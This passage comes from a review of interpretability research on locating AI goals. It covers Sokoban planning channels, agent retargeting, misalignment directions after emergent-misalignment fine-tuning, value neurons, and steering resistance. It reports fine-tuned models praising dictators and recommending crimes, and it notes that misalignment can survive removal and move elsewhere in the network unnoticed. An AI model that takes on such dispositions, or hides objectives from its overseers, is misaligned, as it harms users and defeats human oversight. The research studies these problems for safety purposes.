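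Both reasons apply to an undamaged network, so this redundancy need not have developed as protection against damage. The channels can also refer to different times, so they are not interchangeable copies.

One mechanism for ordering moves could easily be mistaken for self-repair. Suppose an agent has to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square. The short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel at that square, while a long-term channel stores the later move. Once the agent has pushed the first box, the suppression ends and the stored move passes into the short-term "down" channel. If an experimenter silenced the "right" channel, the "down" channel would presumably become active early. This would look like a backup taking over, but the "down" channel would only be carrying the move already planned for the second box.

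Competing routes suppress each other too. When a box can reach its target by going either down and then right or right and then down, both routes are active at first, but the slightly stronger one then shuts off the other. When the researchers set the connections between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. So the network can hold a second plan for the same target and suppress it before the agent acts.

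### What damage does to the Sokoban network

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the path channels by replacing their stored activity at each step with what the network would compute from the previous picture alone, starting with no memory. The channels could still do short calculations but could not build up a plan over many moves.

Wiping all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels, or 63% of them, lowered it by 41.3%, which is 72% of the drop from wiping all 59. This is evidence against strong backups among the path channels, because the drop should have been small if the 22 that kept their memory could have restored the plan.

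These tests grouped the channels by function, not by layer, so they do not show whether the plans in two layers can make up for the loss of the third. An intact layer could use the feedback between layers to rewrite what another has lost. An experimenter could test this by wiping each layer's plan separately and then in pairs. If the layers back each other up, wiping two together should do more damage than the two separate wipes combined.

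Another ablation shows that two components can have similar contents without one being a backup for the other. Each layer has two similar-looking kinds of memory, a cell state and a hidden state. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of each move lowered the solve rate by about 21%. Doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level, so the cell state could not stand in for it.

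The researchers also edited the channels to change the agent's next action. Across 10,000 moves, this worked 88.1% of the time for the box- and agent-movement channels and 99.7% of the time for channels that hold only the next action. The higher figure doesn't mean the goal has been located more accurately, because channels that feed almost directly into the output will control the next action whatever the agent is trying to achieve.

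### Is the plan the objective?

A plan can change from one move to the next while the agent's goal stays the same. Taufeeque and colleagues come closer to describing a goal when they argue that the path channels also work like a value function, which estimates how good an option is. Stronger activity makes a route more likely to survive competition with other routes. When a route runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and weakens it. In their talk, they say more cautiously that they found "sort of a value function".

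The values the network assigns differ from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step and so favoured short solutions. In one test, the network had two partly built routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, and each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer one. With the longer route set back by one square, it chose the shorter one. It seems to favour whichever route connects first and, in a tie, the stronger one. Short routes usually connect first, so this rule normally gives nearly the same result as a preference for short routes.

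A search for the network's objective could therefore find at least two things. One is the set of channels that mark where the targets are, along with the path channels, whose strength determines which route the network takes. Another is the weights that make the network connect boxes to targets, by starting routes at both and extending them. No single activation holds the instruction to put boxes on targets, and every layer takes part in carrying it out.

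The arrangement probably recurs across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues also found short-term and long-term path channels in four more networks they trained from different random starting points. But all five networks had the same design and played the same game, so other kinds of agent may work differently. The researchers also could not interpret 21 of the original network's 96 channels.

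### Agents with reflexes but no goal to edit

Some agents may have no separate goal representation to duplicate. A preliminary experiment looked for such a representation in a transformer with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent earns rewards for many achievements, such as gathering wood, making tools and fighting monsters. If the agent kept track of its current aim, an experimenter might be able to replace that aim with another.

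Probes trained on the network's activity accurately predicted which item the agent would gather or make next. But probes trained on the raw game state did equally well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the next step obvious. Pushing the network's activity along the directions the first probes had found did not make the agent pursue other goals. The probes' success was therefore no evidence of an internal goal.

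Changing the weights worked better. The experimenter trained copies of the agent further, rewarding each for only one thing, such as killing cows or making torches. Moving between 500 and 50,000 of the most-changed weights, at most 1% of the total, from a copy into the original agent gave it about the same score on the new task as the copy. When the experimenter moved the weights for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

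Most likely, the agent has reflexes that particular situations trigger, and the transplanted weights strengthen some of them. This means it can be partly retargeted, but only towards things it has learned to do. The result also shows where further training can install a preference, but the original agent may have stored its own preferences elsewhere. The transplants did not test for backups, because they added behaviour without first removing any.

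A simpler experiment repeatedly switched a small agent's training between collecting blue keys and collecting purple keys. After an initial learning period, the agent regained high scores on either task with too little training to have learned it from scratch, so some useful structure must have survived each switch. The scores are consistent with that structure being either a goal setting that training flips or just the ability to find keys and avoid obstacles.

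### Reading a goal's location from a language model

Language models can also act as agents, which lets researchers look for a goal in a much larger network. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a series of mazes written as text. The prompt showed the walls, the agent and the goal square. The model chose one move at a time, reasoning in writing before each.

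The model followed the stated goal fairly well, but other objects could distract it. In one set of mazes, the researchers added a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. If so, the model, like the mouse, had a second attraction that was active all along.

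The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activity just before it began to reason. A probe with one hidden layer identified about three-quarters of the squares correctly in 11×11 mazes, whereas a linear probe identified fewer than 40%. Even in 15×15 mazes, the better probe's top prediction for the goal's position was on average less than two squares away.

The model's moves also fitted the reconstructed maze. On average, 82.5% were the best available according to the probe's map, and the map could explain more than half of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze. However, about 87% of the moves were the best available in the real maze, so the real maze predicted the model's behaviour better than the map meant to represent its beliefs. As with any successful probe, agreement between the moves and the map does not show that the model used the decoded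 information.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by activation patching. They made pairs of 7×7 mazes that differed in the position of the goal or the agent, and kept only pairs that required different moves and in which the model chose correctly both times. They then copied activity from one run into the other at an early, a middle or a late layer. They tried this at the text describing the whole maze, at only the squares that differed, and at the points just before and after the reasoning, where they had trained their probes. None of the 456 single-layer patches changed the model's move.

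Copying all layers at once did change the move when the researchers did it at the text describing the maze or at the token just before the answer. This is weak evidence about where the goal is held, because neither intervention separates the goal from everything else that differed between the runs. Copying every layer at the token just before the answer replaces the whole calculation that produces the next token, so the answer has to change. Copying every layer of the maze description is close to showing the model the other maze. To check whether patching did general damage, the researchers also patched between mazes that required the same move, and the move stayed the same in all 144 cases.

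Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information behind the choice is spread over several layers. This is plausible in a transformer, because attention can pass information from earlier tokens to later ones at every layer. If an experimenter changes the maze description only at a middle layer, later tokens have already received information from the original version at the layers below, and that may be enough to determine the move. In the mouse's network, by contrast, all information passes through each layer in turn, which helps explain why editing a single activation could redirect the mouse.

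The 456 failures have another possible explanation, at least at the points where the researchers had trained their probes. The model may not use the goal information there at all, in which case replacing it would have no effect even if there were no second copy. Patching two layers together, then three, and so on could help separate the explanations. If patching a few layers together changed the move when patching any one of them did not, that would be evidence that several layers carry the goal redundantly. The published tests patched either one layer or all of them, so they don't show how many layers carry it.

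## Can a language model's values or aims be traced to one internal direction?

When Arghal and colleagues patched the activity of a maze-solving language model, they replaced the goal together with everything else encoded at that point. Other researchers look for a single direction within the activity. In the mid-sized model Qwen2.5-14B, the residual stream holds 5,120 numbers at each token position. These are the coordinates of a point in a 5,120-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space. How far the activity extends along the arrow may track some property, such as whether an answer is honest. Many heads and layers can write along the same direction, so a property could have a single direction even if no single component carries it.

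### Finding and removing a direction

The usual method compares averages. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, took 50 prompts, each with one harmful and one harmless answer, and averaged a model's activity over the tokens of each answer. They then computed

v = average over prompts of (activity on the harmful answer − activity on the harmless answer)

Dividing v by its length gives a direction v̂ of length one. This direction may also reflect other differences between the answers, such as their style. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction for 240 character traits, such as "dramatic", comparing answers written under instructions that encouraged the trait with answers written under instructions that discouraged it.

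To remove a direction, experimenters subtract the part of the activity h that lies along it:

h ← h − (h · v̂)v̂

Ablation removes a direction from an activation h by subtracting (h · v̂)v̂, where v̂ is the unit vector along that direction. If h is (3, 4) and v̂ is (1, 0), then h · v̂ is 3 and the result is (0, 4). *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ablates the direction at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers could otherwise write the signal back. Steering instead adds a multiple of v̂ to h.

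Removing one direction at every layer still leaves any second direction that carries the same information. To check for one, an experimenter can train a new probe on the remaining activity. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports this test for the information the models use to choose between "a" and "an". In all three models tested, the new probe did no better than chance, so no second direction carried this information.

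Other properties are less concentrated in one direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that models could still write in the target language after the main direction for it was removed. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) changed a model's answers by copying in activity from another run. Removing one direction from that activity reduced the rate of changed answers by 19% to 46%, but at least half of the effect survived by a route the paper did not identify. Researchers first described the refusal of harmful requests using one direction, but later work such as *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses several.

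### One direction for misalignment?

The closest studies to a search for a language model's values concern emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Such a model will praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

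Training on a narrow task had apparently changed something general in the model, and Anna Soligo and colleagues reported later in 2025 that they had found it. They extracted a direction from a misaligned model by the method of averages. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), steering the original model along this direction made it misaligned, and removing the direction from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. Models fine-tuned on different data also had similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

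Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, suspected that the directions agreed because the datasets were alike. In the datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations, people ask for advice and get harmful answers. The researchers therefore added a dataset of insecure code and rewrote some of the other datasets as code while keeping their content. They extracted a direction from each fine-tuned model and averaged the similarities between directions over all layers.

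| Base model | Fine-tuning data compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
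| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The directions agree when the training data have a similar format, but can be almost unrelated when the formats differ. Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which had given coherent and misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

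The two directions are nearly at right angles, so removing one leaves the other almost unchanged. It is therefore unsurprising that removing the insecure-code direction did not fix the medical model. The threefold rise is harder to explain. Perhaps that direction carried a signal that suppressed harmful answers in the medical model, much as head 10.7 opposes the name movers in GPT-2 small. Removing it may also have changed the form of the answers, which could affect the score because only coherent answers count. Removing a random direction would help show whether the rise is specific to this one. Whatever the cause, an experimenter who deleted the insecure-code direction in the belief that it controlled misalignment in general would have made this model worse.

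Even within one model, a single direction may blend several others. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning and steered the model with each. Ten stood out, and the strongest, which they call the toxic persona, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others are active on sarcasm.

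These features have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas a satire feature could make it state falsehoods. Different harmful datasets activated different mixtures of the ten features. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. They also found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), the ten most important directions together accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in activity on misaligned answers. Most of the variation therefore lay in a small part of the whole space, but not along a single direction.

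An experiment with honesty also suggests that honesty and harmlessness do not lie on one axis of good values. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and then steered it along an honesty direction taken from the original model. Depending on the steering method, its honesty score rose to 74.6% or 79.4%, well above the original model's 56.3%, yet 20.8% or 24.2% of its answers remained misaligned. If the two values lay on one axis, a model more honest than the original should also have stopped giving harmful answers.

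These researchers have located something best described as a disposition to answer harmfully across many subjects. A goal would lead the model to take different actions that serve the same end, and the usual tests can't reveal that because they consist of separate questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The disposition also varied with the prompt. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that the original model represented as similar to the fine-tuning data. Across four models fine-tuned on insecure code, the correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.75. When they instead instructed the original models to be evil, it averaged −0.08.

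*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the phenomenon depends heavily on superficial properties of the data, such as answer length, and that evidence for a stable internal signature is limited. The training method also matters. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. When they trained only small matrices added to the network, 3.4% of answers were misaligned and the model's activity shifted along the misalignment direction. When they updated all the weights on the same data, 0.3% were misaligned and the activity shifted slightly the other way.

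### Which heads write along the direction?

Different components could still produce similar directions. Haseeb and Tahir tested this in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fine-tuned on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. For each of the 368 attention heads before layer 23, they inserted the head's output from a fine-tuned copy into the original model and measured how far the activity at layer 23 moved towards that copy's misalignment direction.

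Heads 21.1, 21.4 and 18.3 were among the top five in every copy. Transplanting the top five heads together reproduced about a fifth of the shift towards the misalignment direction in the medical copy and about half in the other two. To see whether the heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five with those of the same heads in the original model.

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
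|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads in the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one copy to another, they restored 59% to 119% of the heads' usual effect on the second copy's preference for harmful over harmless answers.

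This is good evidence that the three copies depend on some of the same components, although the behavioural test used only nine prompts. All three datasets also involve advice-seeking, and Li and colleagues had already found that datasets of this kind produce similar directions, so a copy trained on insecure code would be a harder test. Haseeb and Tahir say they have not shown the circuit to be complete, and their search method would miss a backup that is inactive in the intact copy. The 11% to 23% of answers that remained misaligned could come from heads that were active all along, from heads that responded to the replacement, or from the MLP layers.

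### What removal leaves behind

Removing a model's own misalignment direction usually leaves some misalignment. Li and colleagues eliminated about 70% of the misalignment in the Olmo model. Drake and Eberstadt reduced the misalignment rate from 21% to 10% in a model trained on openly harmful data.

Nadaf's experiment shows how much the timing matters. He extracted a small set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. He gave the model the same answer twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, so the difference in its activity could not come from the answer itself. The directions from four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than expected by chance.

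When Nadaf removed these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% without the removal and 27.5% when he removed random directions. The directions were therefore necessary for the misalignment to form, but removing them from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of it. Nadaf notes that the rest may reach the output by other routes, or that removal may be a weaker intervention at that stage. Removal during training also kept the model from learning even the narrow bad advice it was being trained on, so it may have worked by stopping the model from representing a bad character at all.

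*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports a similar contrast for a different unwanted behaviour. Setting four features to zero in a finished model left the behaviour at 88%, whereas holding identified features at zero during training reduced it to 0%. The paper attributes this to redundant circuits that compensate in the finished model. However, the ablation would also have failed if those four features had never driven the behaviour, and the experiment did not show another circuit becoming more active.

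One of Nadaf's own results could also be mistaken for a backup replacing what was removed. He edited a model's weights to stop its components from writing along the misalignment directions. Afterwards, making the model misaligned took no more steering than before, and about 97% of the pattern still lay within the directions he had tried to clear. Nadaf's explanation is that the edit changed parts of the weights that had almost nothing to do with the misalignment.

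Training a model against a direction can cause it to compensate in new ways. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misalignment direction while they fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering along random directions caused no such rise. Nadaf reports that they attribute the rise to training counteracting the steering. Nadaf also cites two earlier attempts to penalise such directions during training. In one, the trait moved to other directions, and in the other, misalignment returned during a second pass through the data.

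The alternative routes may have formed during training, so these results do not show that they existed beforehand. But the results suggest that if researchers locate an objective and then train the network not to use that location, the objective may survive elsewhere in the network without their noticing.

### Neurons that predict success

A network that pursues an objective might also keep track of how well it is doing. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such an estimate in models that solve problems step by step. They trained a probe to predict

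V(s) = the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from the partial solution s

Here "neuron" means a single number in the model's activity at a given layer, not a unit inside an MLP layer. The probe predicted success about as well from fewer than 1% of these neurons as from all of them. The paper calls this subset value neurons.

Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason. Its accuracy on a set of difficult mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 37.0% when they did this in layer 2 and to 1.2% in layer 5. Zeroing the same number of random neurons hardly changed accuracy. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 also cut accuracy on school-level mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8%, but scores on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four percentage points.

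They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, and zeroing those could disrupt many kinds of processing. The factual tests are evidence against a general breakdown, but the comparison used layer 2, where the damage to mathematics was mildest.

The main experiments did not test for backups. The probe's success with 1% of the neurons shows that those neurons are enough to predict the outcome, but the other 99% may hold the same information. Training a new probe on only the remaining neurons would test this. Xu and colleagues also found "dopamine neurons", which track how much each step of reasoning raises or lowers the chance of success. After they zeroed the value neurons in earlier layers, the later dopamine neurons no longer predicted these changes, which suggests that later layers cannot fully rebuild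 the estimate.

The value neurons hold an estimate of success, not a goal. Xu and colleagues chose correctness as the outcome to predict, so the probe could not have revealed that the model was aiming at something else. The estimate may also rest partly on simple cues about difficulty. Before the models began to answer, value neurons separated future successes from failures with an average score of 0.67 across four models and two tests, where 0.5 is chance, while question length alone scored 0.62. Deleting such an estimate could make a model worse at pursuing its objective without changing the objective.

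### Returning to the task while under steering

Self-repair within a forward pass happens while the network computes a single token. A language model can also recover over the course of a long answer, because each new token depends on what it has already written. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this slower kind of recovery in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models to explain how to do various things, and steered each model towards an unrelated subject at every token. They set the steering strength so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

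In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probabilities while being steered towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly relevant explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted in 7.4% of its responses, and in 3.8% of all responses the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models recovered in this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses.

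To find what produces the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues compared the model's features on answers that matched their questions with those on answers shuffled between questions, and identified 26 candidates. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the share of responses with repeated attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, a drop of 25%, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features of similar strength did not reduce recoveries. The 26 features therefore contribute to the restarts, but most restarts happen without them.

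Much of the recovery is a response to the off-topic text. When the researchers gave the off-topic openings to the model without steering, it corrected itself 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. Under steering, it corrected itself 2% to 3% of the time, and about 50% of those corrections succeeded. The model can therefore restart just from reading an irrelevant answer, without detecting the steering inside itself.

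The relevant text in the correction does not fully explain how the model stays on the subject afterwards. McKenzie and colleagues measured the relevance of what the steered model wrote in 447 cases. Its writing scored 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after a relevant opening of the same length as the correction, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The wording of the correction may be especially effective at keeping the model on the subject, or other internal mechanisms may counteract the steering.

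The 26 features are a mixed group that together support a disposition to correct mistakes. They are not the goal of answering the question. That goal remains in the prompt, so if researchers ablate a goal direction and the model drifts off task and then returns, it may have recovered the goal from the prompt and its own writing rather than from a backup representation. Researchers can separate the two explanations by measuring the next token after the ablation, or by giving the ablated and intact models the same fixed text to read.

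## Can several different circuits pass the same test?

Two research teams could locate the same network's objective in different places, and both answers could pass the usual tests. One possible reason is that the network has redundancy, or spare machinery, and each team has found a different working part. Another is that there is only one mechanism, but the tests are too weak to single out one description of it. Redundancy affects what happens when part of the network fails, but multiple explanations can exist even in a network without it.

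### A network small enough to search completely

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for multiple explanations in networks small enough for them to check nearly every candidate. Their main example computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network has two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output.

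There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps:

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two different algorithms can compute whether exactly one of A and B is true. The first computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 when only "A or B" is true. The second computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 when either is true. Both always give the right output, but they are different explanations of what happens inside the network.

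Méloux and colleagues tested every sub-network that connects the inputs to the output, deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then worked out which logical steps each neuron in these circuits could be performing. For example, a neuron that adds its inputs has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 in the four rows of the table. It computes "A or B" if anything above 0.5 counts as "on", but "A and B" if the cut-off is 1.5. A reading of the whole circuit is valid if each neuron's step follows from the steps that feed into it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of 536 each.

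The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the outputs still agreed. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So even intervening on the network's internal states did not settle which algorithm the network uses.

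The count of 85 circuits probably overstates the disagreement, because adding an idle connection to a working circuit may count as making a new one. The competing interpretations are a more serious problem. When the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network then had less unused capacity.

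Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that lets them do so. In the XOR network, the rival algorithms always give the same output, because there are only four possible inputs and each algorithm handles all four correctly. But rival explanations of an agent's objective could predict different behavior, because the agent will meet situations that nobody has tested.

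### Two circuits in GPT-2 small

Nobody can check every sub-network of a language model, but researchers can search repeatedly and penalise each search for reusing connections that earlier ones found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for the task with Mary and John in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They treated a circuit as a set of connections between components and zeroed every connection outside it. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, gave the right name in every test sentence but shared only 96 connections. Across 20 searches, just 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

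Chen, Jin and colleagues distinguish these circuits from backups that become active only after an ablation, and argue that both circuits are at work in the intact model. However, one of their measurements suggests that neither circuit can replace the other. When they removed either one from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, close to guessing between two names. Removing the smaller circuit leaves more than 90% of the larger one's connections in place, so the model should have kept working if the larger circuit were an independent substitute. Both circuits may depend on the few connections they share, or cutting over a thousand connections may do general damage. In either case, a circuit that can do the task alone may not be able to keep the model working when another circuit fails.

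A circuit may also pass the test when run alone by using a method that the intact model does not, which would make it a wrong account of how the model finds the name. The smallest circuit in the study has three connections, from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output. It chose the right name 86.7% of the time, even though head 10.7 lowers the correct name's score in the intact model. The circuit probably succeeds because it cuts off the information the head uses to direct its attention. The head would then attend equally to every word and lower each name's score once for every mention, so "John", which appears twice, would lose more than "Mary", the correct name.

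A more direct way to look for backup circuits is to remove a circuit and search the rest of the network for a replacement. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. It found no strong, compact replacement, but notes that the search could have missed a large, diffuse one.

### Do different circuits do the same job?

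*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains a random sequence of words, some unrelated words, and then the start of the sequence again. The model has to supply the word that came next the first time. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands and added a fifth condition that mixed them. They extracted three circuits per condition from each model, 75 in all.

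In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of their combined connections, but two circuits from the same band shared only 38%, so most of the difference came from the search itself. A researcher who compared just one circuit from each band might wrongly conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

To compare what the circuits do, Makou and colleagues started with the connections shared by all five conditions and added those found in only one band. The added connections improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the shared connections lacked. When the researchers copied the activity at the end of one prompt into a prompt from another band, these models gave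 the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

This evidence would be weak if the method could not tell different mechanisms apart. To test this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and answer from a memorised table after another. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup on MLP layers. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

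Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks from a set of interchangeable circuits, but they do not claim to have shown that the models contain several independent routes. Showing this would require ablating several of the circuits in the full model, alone and together, to see whether one can make up for another.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same software would give a regulator the same account of a model. Using GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John, Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, including the search method, the type of ablation and the measure of success. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to convert each circuit into a statement of how many components it used and whether it lay mainly in early, middle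 or late layers.

Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common, from 28.5%, placed it in late layers. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of the test sentences. Mahale compared this with the agreement expected by chance using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.015, and Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

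That conclusion calls for caution because many of the circuits barely performed the task. A third had only ten connections, and accuracy at the least accurate circuit size was 51%. Two circuits that answer at random will agree only by chance. At the most accurate size, circuits were right 95% of the time and agreed on up to 92% of sentences. Their kappa was still low because, when accuracy is that high, kappa depends on whether the circuits fail on the same few sentences. The intact model gets more than 99% of such sentences right, so most of these failures must come from cutting the circuit out of the model. The failures show that the extracted circuits are damaged in different ways, but not that the circuits reach their correct answers by different mechanisms.

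Circuit size also distorts structural comparisons. The median pair shared 4% of its connections, but a ten-connection circuit entirely inside a 10,000-connection one shares only 0.1% by this measure. Pairs of those two sizes make up 18% of all pairs. Mahale reports a similar problem with the statements. Among circuits of equal size, location alone differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The analyst's choices therefore still affect where the behaviour seems to be, though much less than the headline figure suggests.

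### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers often report that changing a group of neurons changes a model's answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is needed for the effect. A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. Zeroing the selected neurons had nearly the same effect on new questions. But the margin hardly changed when Yavuz instead replaced the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions. The zeroing results alone would usually count as good evidence that these neurons help the model find capitals.

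The two ablations disagree because the neurons' activity is nearly constant. It typically varied by 0.12 between questions, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing removes this steady signal, while resampling replaces it with almost the same signal. Zero ablation therefore shows that the model depends on the neurons for every question, and resample ablation shows that they carry little or no information about which city is correct. An agent could contain similar components. Setting one to zero might stop the agent from pursuing any target, even though the component holds no information about which target.

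The other experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but the model first has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz copied the activity of 12 neurons from a question whose answer was Simba, and the model began to prefer "Simba". The same method changed the preferred answer for 28 of 32 questions across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Copying the activity of random neurons never changed it. Resampling these groups' activity from other questions also did substantial damage, unlike resampling the group for capitals.

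Changing the answer rarely required the full group. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

Simple addition can produce two such subsets even without two separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons can change the answer, so the group splits into three subsets that each succeed. If the margin is 7.5, the change takes eight neurons, so any two successful subsets must overlap. Only the margin differs between the two cases. Consistent with this, non-overlapping subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results,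 so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

### Task, unit or criterion?

Differences between tasks explain little of the conflict between Makou's and Mahale's results. When Makou and colleagues repeated the core of their study using subject–verb agreement, they again found different circuits that mostly worked on each other's inputs. Chen, Jin and colleagues found many distinct circuits with near-perfect accuracy on Mahale's task and model. But some tasks do involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits from variants of one task can work poorly on each other's examples.

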